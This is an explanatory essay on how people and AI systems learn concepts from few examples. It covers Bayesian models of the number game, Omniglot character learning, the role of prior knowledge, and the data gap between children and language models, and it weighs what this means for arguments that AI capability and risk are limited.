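# Learning concepts from few examples: what AI systems can do, and what it means for their capability and risk

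## What it is to have a concept, and the argument at issue

A concept is a mental or computational representation of a kind, property or relation that a person or system can apply to new cases and use in inference. Concept learning is forming a concept from particular cases. People often learn a usable concept from one or a few examples. The leading AI systems learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and some researchers have argued that this difference limits how intelligent, and therefore how dangerous, such systems can become.

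A child's idea of a zebra shows what having a concept involves. Suppose she sees one zebra at a zoo. A week later she sees another in a picture book and names it correctly, although it is smaller, flatter and facing the other way. This is sorting. She also infers, without being told, that the animal in the book eats, sleeps and once had a mother. She can follow a story about a zebra that drives a bus, because she can combine the idea of a zebra with ideas she has never seen paired with it. She still has the idea the next summer, and it is the same idea whether she sees the animal, the drawing or the word.

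It is possible to have some of these abilities without the others, and sorting requires the least. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives speech sounds as an example. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between "r" and "l", but hearing it does not require a representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thought. Similarly, labeling photographs of zebras correctly does not alone show that a program can do much more than sort.

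### Theories of concepts

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be representations, physical things in the brain that stand for things in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two other views. Some philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, so that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others hold that a concept is an abstract object, the meaning of a word, which exists whether or not anyone has it in mind. Someone who takes concepts to be abilities can settle whether a machine has one by watching what it does, while someone who takes them to be representations has a reason to look inside the machine.

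Another dispute is about what a concept contains. The oldest answer is that it contains a definition. On this view, a bachelor is an unmarried man, and we classify someone as a bachelor by checking both conditions. Few other words have turned out to have such definitions. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and they have not agreed on a replacement. Definitions also fail to explain some psychological facts. For example, people judge that an apple is a fruit faster than they judge that a plum is, which is odd if both meet the same conditions.

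In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people classify by prototype instead, a set of properties that members of a kind typically have. A penguin has enough of the typical properties of birds to count as a bird, though an atypical one. On a related view, people store a few examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new objects with those. Both accounts explain why typical cases are easier to classify, but both have trouble with cases where appearances mislead. Children reliably judge that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. The prototype account also has trouble with combined concepts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although bright colours are not part of the prototype of a pet or of a fish.

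The skunk result favours the view that a concept works like a term in a small scientific theory. Children seem to assume that a hidden nature makes an animal what it is and causes its visible features. This view has a problem of its own. If a concept gets its content from everything a person believes about the subject, it will change whenever those beliefs change. Two people with different beliefs about skunks would then not share the concept, and one person might not keep it from year to year.

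The theories differ over what someone could learn from a single zebra. If a concept is a definition, one zebra is not enough, because it doesn't show which of its features are necessary for being a zebra. If a concept is a set of stored examples, one zebra provides the first example. If a concept is part of a theory, a child with a rough theory of animals can add the zebra to it as a new kind of animal.

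Psychologists now largely accept that prototypes, examples and theories all play a part, on different occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question of how concepts are structured as unsettled, and a minority of researchers would drop the notion of a concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a distinction that renders the disagreement less troubling. It uses "concept" for the representation and "conception" for the information that the representation gives access to. Somebody planning to hunt birds and somebody planning to keep them as pets use different information, but both are thinking about birds. The stability of a concept must therefore mean something weaker than the same facts coming to mind every time, for instance that the concept keeps picking out the same things.

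### The generality constraint

The child's ability to follow the story about the bus has a more exact counterpart in philosophy. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), held that anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. The same goes for the subject of the thought. Evans pictured each thought as the crossing point of two series:

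- *a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F, and so on;
- *a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H, and so on.

A child who can think that the zebra is asleep and that the lion is hungry must also be able to think that the zebra is hungry and that the lion is asleep. If she could think only the first two thoughts, we would have reason to doubt that she had separate concepts of the zebra, the lion, sleep and hunger. She might instead have two unstructured responses to two familiar scenes. Philosophers call this requirement the generality constraint. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an objection to neural networks on a closely related idea, systematicity.

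How much the constraint demands depends on what sort of ability is in question, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the possible substitutions the thinker must manage, as *Varieties of the generality constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) points out. On the strictest reading of all three, even normal adults fail, while the loosest makes the constraint trivial. Evans himself excluded combinations that mismatch categories, so a person can have the concept of a prime number without being able to make sense of the grammatical sentence "Caesar is prime". He also conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". A later paper, *The generality of particular thought*, rejects the strong version and defends a weaker one. A test that required every possible recombination would therefore hold AI systems to a standard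 that people do not meet.

### How a language model learns

Most of the dispute about AI and concepts concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. The weights determine how the network responds to any input, and training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce a measure of error.

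The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer takes a huge collection of text and code, often trillions of words, and trains the network to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Formally, the network learns to estimate

P(next token | all the tokens before it).

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text, so after "To be or not to" it should give a high probability to "be". A model trained this way is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then train it further on good answers to sample requests and on human rankings of its replies.

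Reinforcement learning has become a large part of this later training. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and a person or a program scores them. The training procedure then shifts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The score only shows which attempts went well, and does not give the model a correct answer to copy, as the text in pretraining does.

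In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. The question, any documents, a few worked examples and the model's own notes so far are all in the input, which serves as working memory. The network can use all of it when computing the next token. If a user describes an invented animal in two sentences and then asks about it, the model can often answer sensibly without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Complaints about how much data AI needs are mostly about the slow adjustment of weights, while the child's encounter with the zebra looks more like the example of the invented animal. But the child keeps the concept afterwards, whereas the model has it only while the description, or some saved record of it, remains in its input.

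### Testing behaviour and looking inside

One way to test whether a person or a machine has a concept is to present new cases and score the responses, but Millière and Buckner warn that the score is only fallible evidence of the underlying competence. A model can do well because the test questions were in its training data, or because some superficial feature happens to correlate with the right answer. It can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The classic example of misleading success is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to its questioner's posture. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

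Researchers can read and alter a neural network's internal states, which the horse's examiners could not do with the horse. For example, given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To see whether the model represents the subject as plural, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the researcher has to intervene by erasing the information about number, leaving the rest intact, and checking whether the model then gets verbs wrong. Millière and Buckner report one such experiment in which the model did get verbs wrong.

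Behavioural and internal tests can give opposite results for the same system. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Two of the networks draw a skull whose left and right sides match, so a test of their output would credit both with having captured the symmetry. In one network, slightly changing the weights changes both halves of the skull together, because the network encodes the symmetry once and uses it for both sides. The other network, trained by the standard method, has two uncorrelated pathways, one for each side, and nothing inside it represents the symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree on everything one would ordinarily observe and still disagree once somebody intervenes.

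A drawing network is very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues use the skull as a metaphor for the whole behaviour of a large model, but they establish only that the same hidden disorder is possible in large models, not that it is common. By contrast, Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models form internal structures comparable to human understanding. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports representations that combine the structure of definitions with the graded character of prototypes, much as human concepts seem to.

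### The argument from concepts to risk

The case against current AI draws on all of this. Few authors state it in full, but its steps are as follows.

1. The highest intelligence needs concepts that a learner acquires from few examples, applies generally, combines freely and holds steady.
2. Current AI does not form such concepts.
3. More data and more computing power do not supply them.
4. So the capability of this kind of AI will stop short of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
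5. So the gravest risks from AI are remote.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presented a well-known version of the early steps in 2018, in a critique of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) that listed its need for large amounts of data first among its weaknesses. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* defends premises 2 and 3 more fully. Chollet describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which works only near the data it was fitted to. He calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who can handle a new situation with little or no data. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few. Chollet adds that larger models score better because the usual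 tests reward memorising, and that the basic faults remain despite growth of four or five orders of magnitude since 2017.

Mitchell's criticism centres on abstraction. She takes concepts to be mental models that let people predict the results of actions in new situations. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an experiment she ran with Martha Lewis. When asked what *ijkl* should become if *abcd* becomes *abce*, people and language models both answer *ijkm*. Mitchell and Lewis then posed such problems in a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People still did well, but every GPT model they tested did worse. This was in early 2024, so the result is evidence about the models of that time. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), she still doubted that language models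 had the world models and capacity for analogy needed to handle novelty. She also remarked that human generality comes more from social life than from individual minds, which is hard to reconcile with premise 1 if that premise is about what a single learner must have in its head.

Mitchell also comes close to the argument's conclusion. In a newspaper essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she wrote that discussions of superhuman AI suffered from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". In the interview she suggested that science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios too seriously. But she does worry that people will trust AI too much and hand over control to it.

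Different evidence bears on each step. Premise 1 is a claim about what intelligence requires, so a system that learned slowly and still reached the highest level would refute it. Premise 2 can be tested directly. Behavioural tests use unfamiliar tasks, new combinations of known parts and reworded questions, while internal tests use probes and interventions. Premise 2 is also ambiguous between forming a concept from few examples and having the concept at all. Someone who needed to see a thousand zebras to form the concept may now have the same concept as a child who needed only a few, so evidence that AI learns inefficiently does not show that the concepts it ends up with are defective.

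Testing premise 3 requires comparing smaller and larger models. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023), an early comparison, addressed Mitchell and David Krakauer's question of whether scaling up language models gives them better concepts. It compared how models arrange a vocabulary of 20,000 words with a separately built map of how the corresponding things are related, and found that larger and better models were more human-like. This counts against premise 3 with respect to how concepts are organised, but it doesn't show how many examples a model needs to learn a new concept.

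Conclusion 4 has to be tested against what AI systems have achieved, and that has changed. Chollet's book describes a language model as helpless when given anything with no direct equivalent in its training data. In September 2026, after OpenAI's new model had done very well on ARC-AGI, a test made of unfamiliar puzzles, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was now how robust that ability is.

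Conclusion 5 needs the extra assumption that the gravest risks arise only from superintelligence. Evidence about misuse, accidents and loss of control in weaker systems would test this assumption. Marcus does not draw the reassuring conclusion. In the same post, he rejected the idea that the puzzle results amount to human-level general intelligence. He also wrote that not knowing how the system works left him less sure what new risks it might bring, and that he doubted the world was ready.

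## Why a few examples can be enough

A child who has been shown one zebra can correctly name the next one she sees, even though a single example doesn't establish which features make an animal a zebra. In 1960, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated this difficulty with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but "animal", "running" and "part of a rabbit" also fit what the linguist saw.

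Further examples rule out some possibilities but can leave an enormous number. Suppose a concept is any set of whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each number is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets. Learning that 2, 8, 16 and 64 belong to the hidden set still leaves 2^96 possibilities. Exactly half of these contain 32, and the same is true of 33. A learner who treats all the remaining sets as equally likely therefore has no more reason to expect 32 than 33, and a fifth or even a fiftieth example would not help with the numbers still unseen.

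To generalise at all, a learner must start with assumptions about which concepts are likely. These assumptions are called a prior or an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem states this point for learning in general. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learners have exactly the same average accuracy, so a method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others.

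Learning is possible despite the theorem, because some problems occur more often than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects this to David Hume's problem of induction. We expect nature to stay regular because it has been regular so far. That reasoning is circular because it uses induction to justify induction. Nobody has found a non-circular justification, but a learner cannot learn anything without assuming that nature will stay regular.

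The assumption can be quite general. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost all randomly chosen datasets would be highly complex, whereas real problems mostly generate simple ones, and they argue that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. In their experiments, networks designed for one field, such as computer vision, could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. The theorem therefore requires a learner to have some prior, but not a separate one for every subject.

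### The number game

In 1999 the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum published a model of how people generalise from a few examples, using a task called the number game. A computer program has a hidden rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The participant sees one or more numbers that fit the rule and then judges whether other numbers fit it. If the only example is 16, the rule could be powers of two, square numbers, even numbers or numbers ending in 6. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) lists stranger rules that also fit, including "97 and 16" and "odds but also 16".

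Tenenbaum's model uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing the examples *X*:

P(h | X) is proportional to P(X | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any examples. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is right. The model assumes that the program draws each example at random from the concept. Any particular member then has a probability of one over the number of members, and for *n* examples

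P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)^n

as long as *h* contains all of them. If it does not, the likelihood is zero. The table applies this to several hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Members up to 100 | Likelihood of 16 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/6,250,000 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1,296 |
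| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/625 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/256 |

After 16 alone, the likelihood ratio of "powers of two" to "even numbers" is 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Each further power of two multiplies the ratio by the same amount, so after 16, 8, 2 and 64 it is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", four random draws would be unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum called this preference for smaller concepts the size principle. It explains how a learner can reject a concept that is too broad without seeing a counterexample. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) contrasts this with standard machine learning, where a program that learns to sort things into two classes needs examples of both.

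The size principle alone would lead to absurd choices, as the last two rows show. "Powers of two except 32" has about twice the likelihood of "powers of two", and a bare list of the four examples has about five times the likelihood. People choose neither, and in the model this is because of the prior. If a learner initially considers "powers of two except 32" a thousand times less plausible than "powers of two", the plain rule is still ahead by about 480 to 1 after the four examples. The model also leaves out most strange rules altogether. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that the model contains 5,084 hypotheses, all either mathematical rules, such as odd numbers or multiples of some number, or intervals, such as the numbers from 20 to 30. The rest of the 10^30 possible sets have a prior probability of zero.

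To judge whether 64 fits the rule, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain 64, rather than settling on one hypothesis. Suppose the only candidates are the first four in the table and they start out equally likely. After seeing 16, the model gives 64 a 74% chance of fitting the rule, because 64 is even, a square and a power of two. It gives 36 a 57% chance and 24 only 5%. The other three examples rule out squares and numbers ending in 6, and they lower the chance for 24 to about 0.02%.

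People behave roughly like this, but they are less decisive. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that other powers of two belong and think 23 extremely unlikely, but they still consider 24 possible. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a search by AI agents for a better model of 272,700 human responses. In the model they found, each example counts as weaker evidence than it would for an ideal Bayesian learner. If each example counted for half as much, the odds in favour of powers of two would be about 70 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1.

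The order of the examples also affects what people conclude, although it makes no difference to Bayes' rule. According to *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), people who first see 30, 31 and 33 decide on something like "numbers around 30" and stick to it, even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes late, they decide on multiples of three and ignore the 31. A distracting second task makes them stick to their first idea more. The paper reproduces this with a model that keeps only a few hypotheses at a time, which suggests that people approximate the Bayesian calculation with limited memory.

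In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which ones matter for predicting how people generalize. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch between the full model and people was 0.30, with the model's preference for rules over intervals adjusted to fit. Removing the size principle only raised the mismatch to 0.33. When the model used only its single best hypothesis, the mismatch doubled to 0.60, and when it ignored the prior as well, the mismatch reached 0.66. So most of the model's success at predicting people comes from considering many plausible hypotheses, and the prior determines which hypotheses those are.

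They gave the same task to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Shown a single number, it mostly accepted only that number, whereas people generalised to nearby numbers and to rules such as "multiples of 5". The version of the Bayesian model with no prior described o1-mini best. This fits the failure, because the hypothesis with the highest likelihood after one example is the set containing only that example. With four examples, o1-mini matched the full model about as closely as people did. The result illustrates learning without a suitable prior, but it is poor evidence about current systems because all the language models in the study date from 2024.

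### Learning a written character from one example

In the number game, unlike in most learning, the researcher can write down all the hypotheses. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tried something closer to everyday concepts. Their collection, Omniglot, has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the main test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.

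Their own model, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program combines simple pen movements into strokes, places each stroke in relation to the others, and adds the wobble of a human hand. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how the model, given one image, searches for a program that could have produced it. The model can then draw a new example by running the program again, and it recognises other people's drawings by finding which character's program explains them best. The prior determines which programs are plausible. The assumption that characters are made of strokes is built in, and the model learns the rest of the prior from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, including recordings of people drawing them.

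A later review, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), gives the error rates. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, although they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The stroke model was wrong 3.3% of the time. A simple neural network for images was wrong 13.5% of the time, and the best network of the time was wrong 8.0% of the time after training on many altered copies of the images. The stroke model could also do things that these networks could not, such as draw new versions of a character. When judges had to tell its drawings from people's, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

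The comparison was not quite even, because the networks learned from images alone, without the recordings of pen movements. It shows how much it helps to know that people make characters by moving a pen, but not that the Bayesian method would learn faster than a neural network that started with the same knowledge. The difference grew when the models had only five background alphabets to learn from, which Lake and colleagues considered closer to most people's experience. The stroke model's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the simple network's rose to 23%.

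Neural networks have since overtaken both people and the stroke model on the recognition test. Much of the early progress was on easier versions, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. One network's error rate rose from 4.0% on an easier version to 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) built a network that compares two images part by part. Its error rate on the original test was 2.5%, and it made no errors when it could assume that the 20 drawings it had to identify were all of different characters. With five background alphabets, its error rate was 21%. Adding rotated copies of the characters as new characters reduced this to 4.9%. So a network can learn from data much of what the researchers had built into the stroke model, but it needs more characters to do so.

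*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024), by contrast, uses no background training. Its model draws convincing characters and recognises them well, though not as well as people do. This counts against Lake and colleagues' view that learning from scratch cannot work here, although the model is still biased by the fixed form it uses to describe every shape. Omniglot is a limited guide to human creativity. As *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out, the people who drew the characters were told to copy them as accurately as possible, so their drawings vary less than they otherwise might.

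### What people know before they start

The stroke model has more specific prior knowledge about unfamiliar alphabets than most people do. Lake, Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman made a broader proposal in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017). They described two kinds of "start-up software" that children have early in development. One is intuitive physics. Infants keep track of objects over time and do not expect them to move in physically impossible ways. The other is intuitive psychology. Infants understand that other people have goals and beliefs. Both speed up later learning because they apply to almost everything a child meets. For example, a child can expect a new toy to fall when she drops it. The proposal also includes the capacity to build causal models from reusable parts and to get better at learning through experience with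 related tasks.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps players by making it harder to use. They designed a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. They then changed the game's appearance but kept its layout, rules and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

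| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks covering the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
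| All of these object cues masked at once | 20 | 40 |

The most general assumptions helped people most. Knowing that keys open doors helped, but less than knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 people did so when both were plain blocks. When all the cues were masked, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and some of those who finished said they had memorised the route.

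To check whether the altered games were simply visually harder, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places to climb did not significantly affect the program. Only the version in which similar things looked different slowed it, to about half its usual speed. They attributed this to the program's type of neural network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking patches of an image alike.

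These results do not explain the whole difference between people and that program. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. At the same rate of pressing, 20 minutes of the fully masked game would take people about 60,000 presses, still far fewer than the program needed in the easier game. Some of the remaining difference may come from knowledge that the masking left intact, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Some may also come from people having a better way of learning, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

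Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people saw a princess and assumed that reaching her was the goal. They went straight to her, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving a machine the same knowledge

If people learn quickly because of prior knowledge, a program with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA. The program assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that things happen when objects touch, that some objects chase or flee, and that the player wins or loses when certain objects are all gone. It has to learn the particular rules, such as that touching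 a red block is fatal.

Even with only ten kinds of object, these assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games, far more than there are sets of numbers up to 100. EMPA gives all of these games the same prior probability. It can still learn quickly because each game description is made of separate rules, and because EMPA assumes that objects of the same kind always behave the same way. One collision between the player and a red block can therefore be enough to determine what every red block does. EMPA also chooses its own examples by planning moves that cause collisions it has not yet observed. Once it has learned enough, it uses the rules to simulate the game and find a way to win.

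The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games that showed every object as a coloured block. They measured efficiency by combining how many levels a player won with how few steps it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and did better than them on about two-thirds. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and had not solved the other three after a million.

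This is good evidence that the right prior can make an enormous difference, but the conditions suited EMPA unusually well. The researchers described the games in the same language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the correct description of each game was always among the hypotheses it could form. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find objects in an image. Tsividis and colleagues say they do not know whether the approach would work where the world fits the program's assumptions less closely. Knowledge of objects was also not enough by itself. When the researchers replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, it failed to win many of the games, about as often as DDQN did.

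### Where a machine's prior could come from

EMPA's designers supplied its prior, which is hard to do for every subject. According to *WorldLLM* (2025), programs that reason with explicit theories usually need less data than neural networks, but most of them rely on people to specify by hand which theories they may consider. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice researchers design a new set of hypotheses for each kind of task.

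Their own system, TheoryCoder, gets part of its prior from a language model. The researchers supply some general notions, such as moving to a place. The language model then writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do in the game, and revises it when the predictions turn out wrong. Python can express far more than EMPA's game language can, which would normally make the search for the right program hopeless. The language model makes the search manageable because it was trained on a vast amount of code and can generate plausible programs. Ahmed and colleagues say this reduces but does not remove the need for hand-made hypotheses.

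*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* also provides direct evidence that a neural network can learn a prior that somebody else worked out. A network trained on the output of Tenenbaum's number-game model came to make predictions very similar to the model's. The mathematics of the number game doesn't require a learner to store its prior as a list of hypotheses.

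An instruction can supply part of a prior too. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, turned Quine's puzzle into a test for AI models that take images. A model sees one picture of an invented creature that belongs to a category and a few pictures of creatures that do not, then decides whether other creatures belong. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748. When the instructions added that the category depended on a single feature of shape, texture or pattern, the scores rose to 0.886 and 0.904. The pictures were the same, so the improvement came from knowing what kind of category to look for. Models this recent can evidently learn a category from very few pictures, but they do not reliably work out for themselves which features to consider.

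This affects the first two premises of the argument from concepts to risk. Learning from few examples depends so heavily on the prior that comparing two learners means little without knowing what each knew beforehand. Evolution may have given people part of their prior, and childhood experience adds to it. Pretraining might give a language model its prior, so a system could need a huge amount of data once and then only a few examples of each new concept. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how much of this knowledge machines can acquire purely from experience and how much designers would do better to build in.

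## How much data people and machines need

Language models are trained on far more language than any child hears. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2026) estimates that young children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by age three. Developers train even freely available language models on trillions of words. Researchers call this difference the data gap.

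Counts for later ages are rougher. A common round figure for the early teens is 100 million words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood. The leading American AI companies do not publish how much text they use for training, but Patel estimates tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

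| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child by age 3 | 4 to 40 million words |
| Child by the early teens | about 100 million words |
| Adult of 18 | about 200 million words |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 300 billion tokens |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion tokens |
| Leading models in 2026 (estimate) | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |

The size of the gap depends on which rows one compares. GPT-3 had about 3,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old, while Qwen 3 had about a million times as much as a three-year-old in a talkative family. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 to 10 trillion for large models, so the ratio could be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. Patel's figures give a ratio of 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, so his "close to a million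 fold" holds only at the top of his range. He also counts each word as one token. Frank's 24 million words of speech to children came to about 47 million tokens, so this can overstate the gap by up to a factor of two.

A bigger problem is that these learners end up knowing different things. Sample efficiency is the amount of data needed to reach a given level of skill, but a large language model has learned dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Dividing the amount of data it received by the amount a child receives therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from learning inefficiently and how much from learning more. To separate the two, researchers have trained language models on about as much language as a child gets and measured what they learn.

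### Word learning in children and in small models

Frank's study does this for vocabulary. He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had filled in a checklist at least three times, marking the words the child could say.

Frank's model of word learning treats each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and the child begins to say the word when the bucket is full. Formally, the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

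P(child says the word) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Ability grows with the child's age *t*:

θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18 months) + a constant

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns to begin with, and κ is the acceleration exponent. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, a month of listening at age three adds as much as a month at age one. If κ is greater than 1, each month adds more as the child gets older.

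The estimates of κ in the five sets of records ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 5% chance of saying some word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be about 7% with κ at 1 and 53% with κ at 10.6. Frank also estimated from transcripts how often children hear each word before they say it, and the number falls steeply with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A version of the model without acceleration predicted that children would not learn many of their early words until adolescence.

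Frank then trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI designed in 2019, on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He estimated κ for each word by following models through their training, and again by comparing models trained on between half a million and 24 million words. Both methods gave values around 1. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove, no matter how much the model had already learned, whereas in children the corresponding rate increased.

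Frank offers this as a possible explanation of the data gap. There are at least two possible reasons for the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, while a network of fixed design has no equivalent change. Children also use the words and grammar they know to work out what a new word means, as one would expect if much of fast learning comes from the prior. Because κ measures growth with age, it combines the two effects. Changes in what children hear are a less likely reason, since parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and giving language models easy text first does not reliably help the models learn.

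The study has other limits. A parent's checklist records what a child says, so a child who is only getting better at speaking will seem to be learning words faster. Frank scored the models on how well they predicted each word, which did not require them to speak. Nobody changed what the children heard, so the evidence for acceleration is that the statistical model fits well. The version of GPT-2 he used, with 124 million weights, is also tiny by current standards. Frank notes that language models do come to learn from examples in their input, though typically only after vastly more data than children receive. His results therefore concern ordinary pretraining at a small scale and do not show how many times a current model would need to see the word "ibex".

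### Models trained on a child's amount of language

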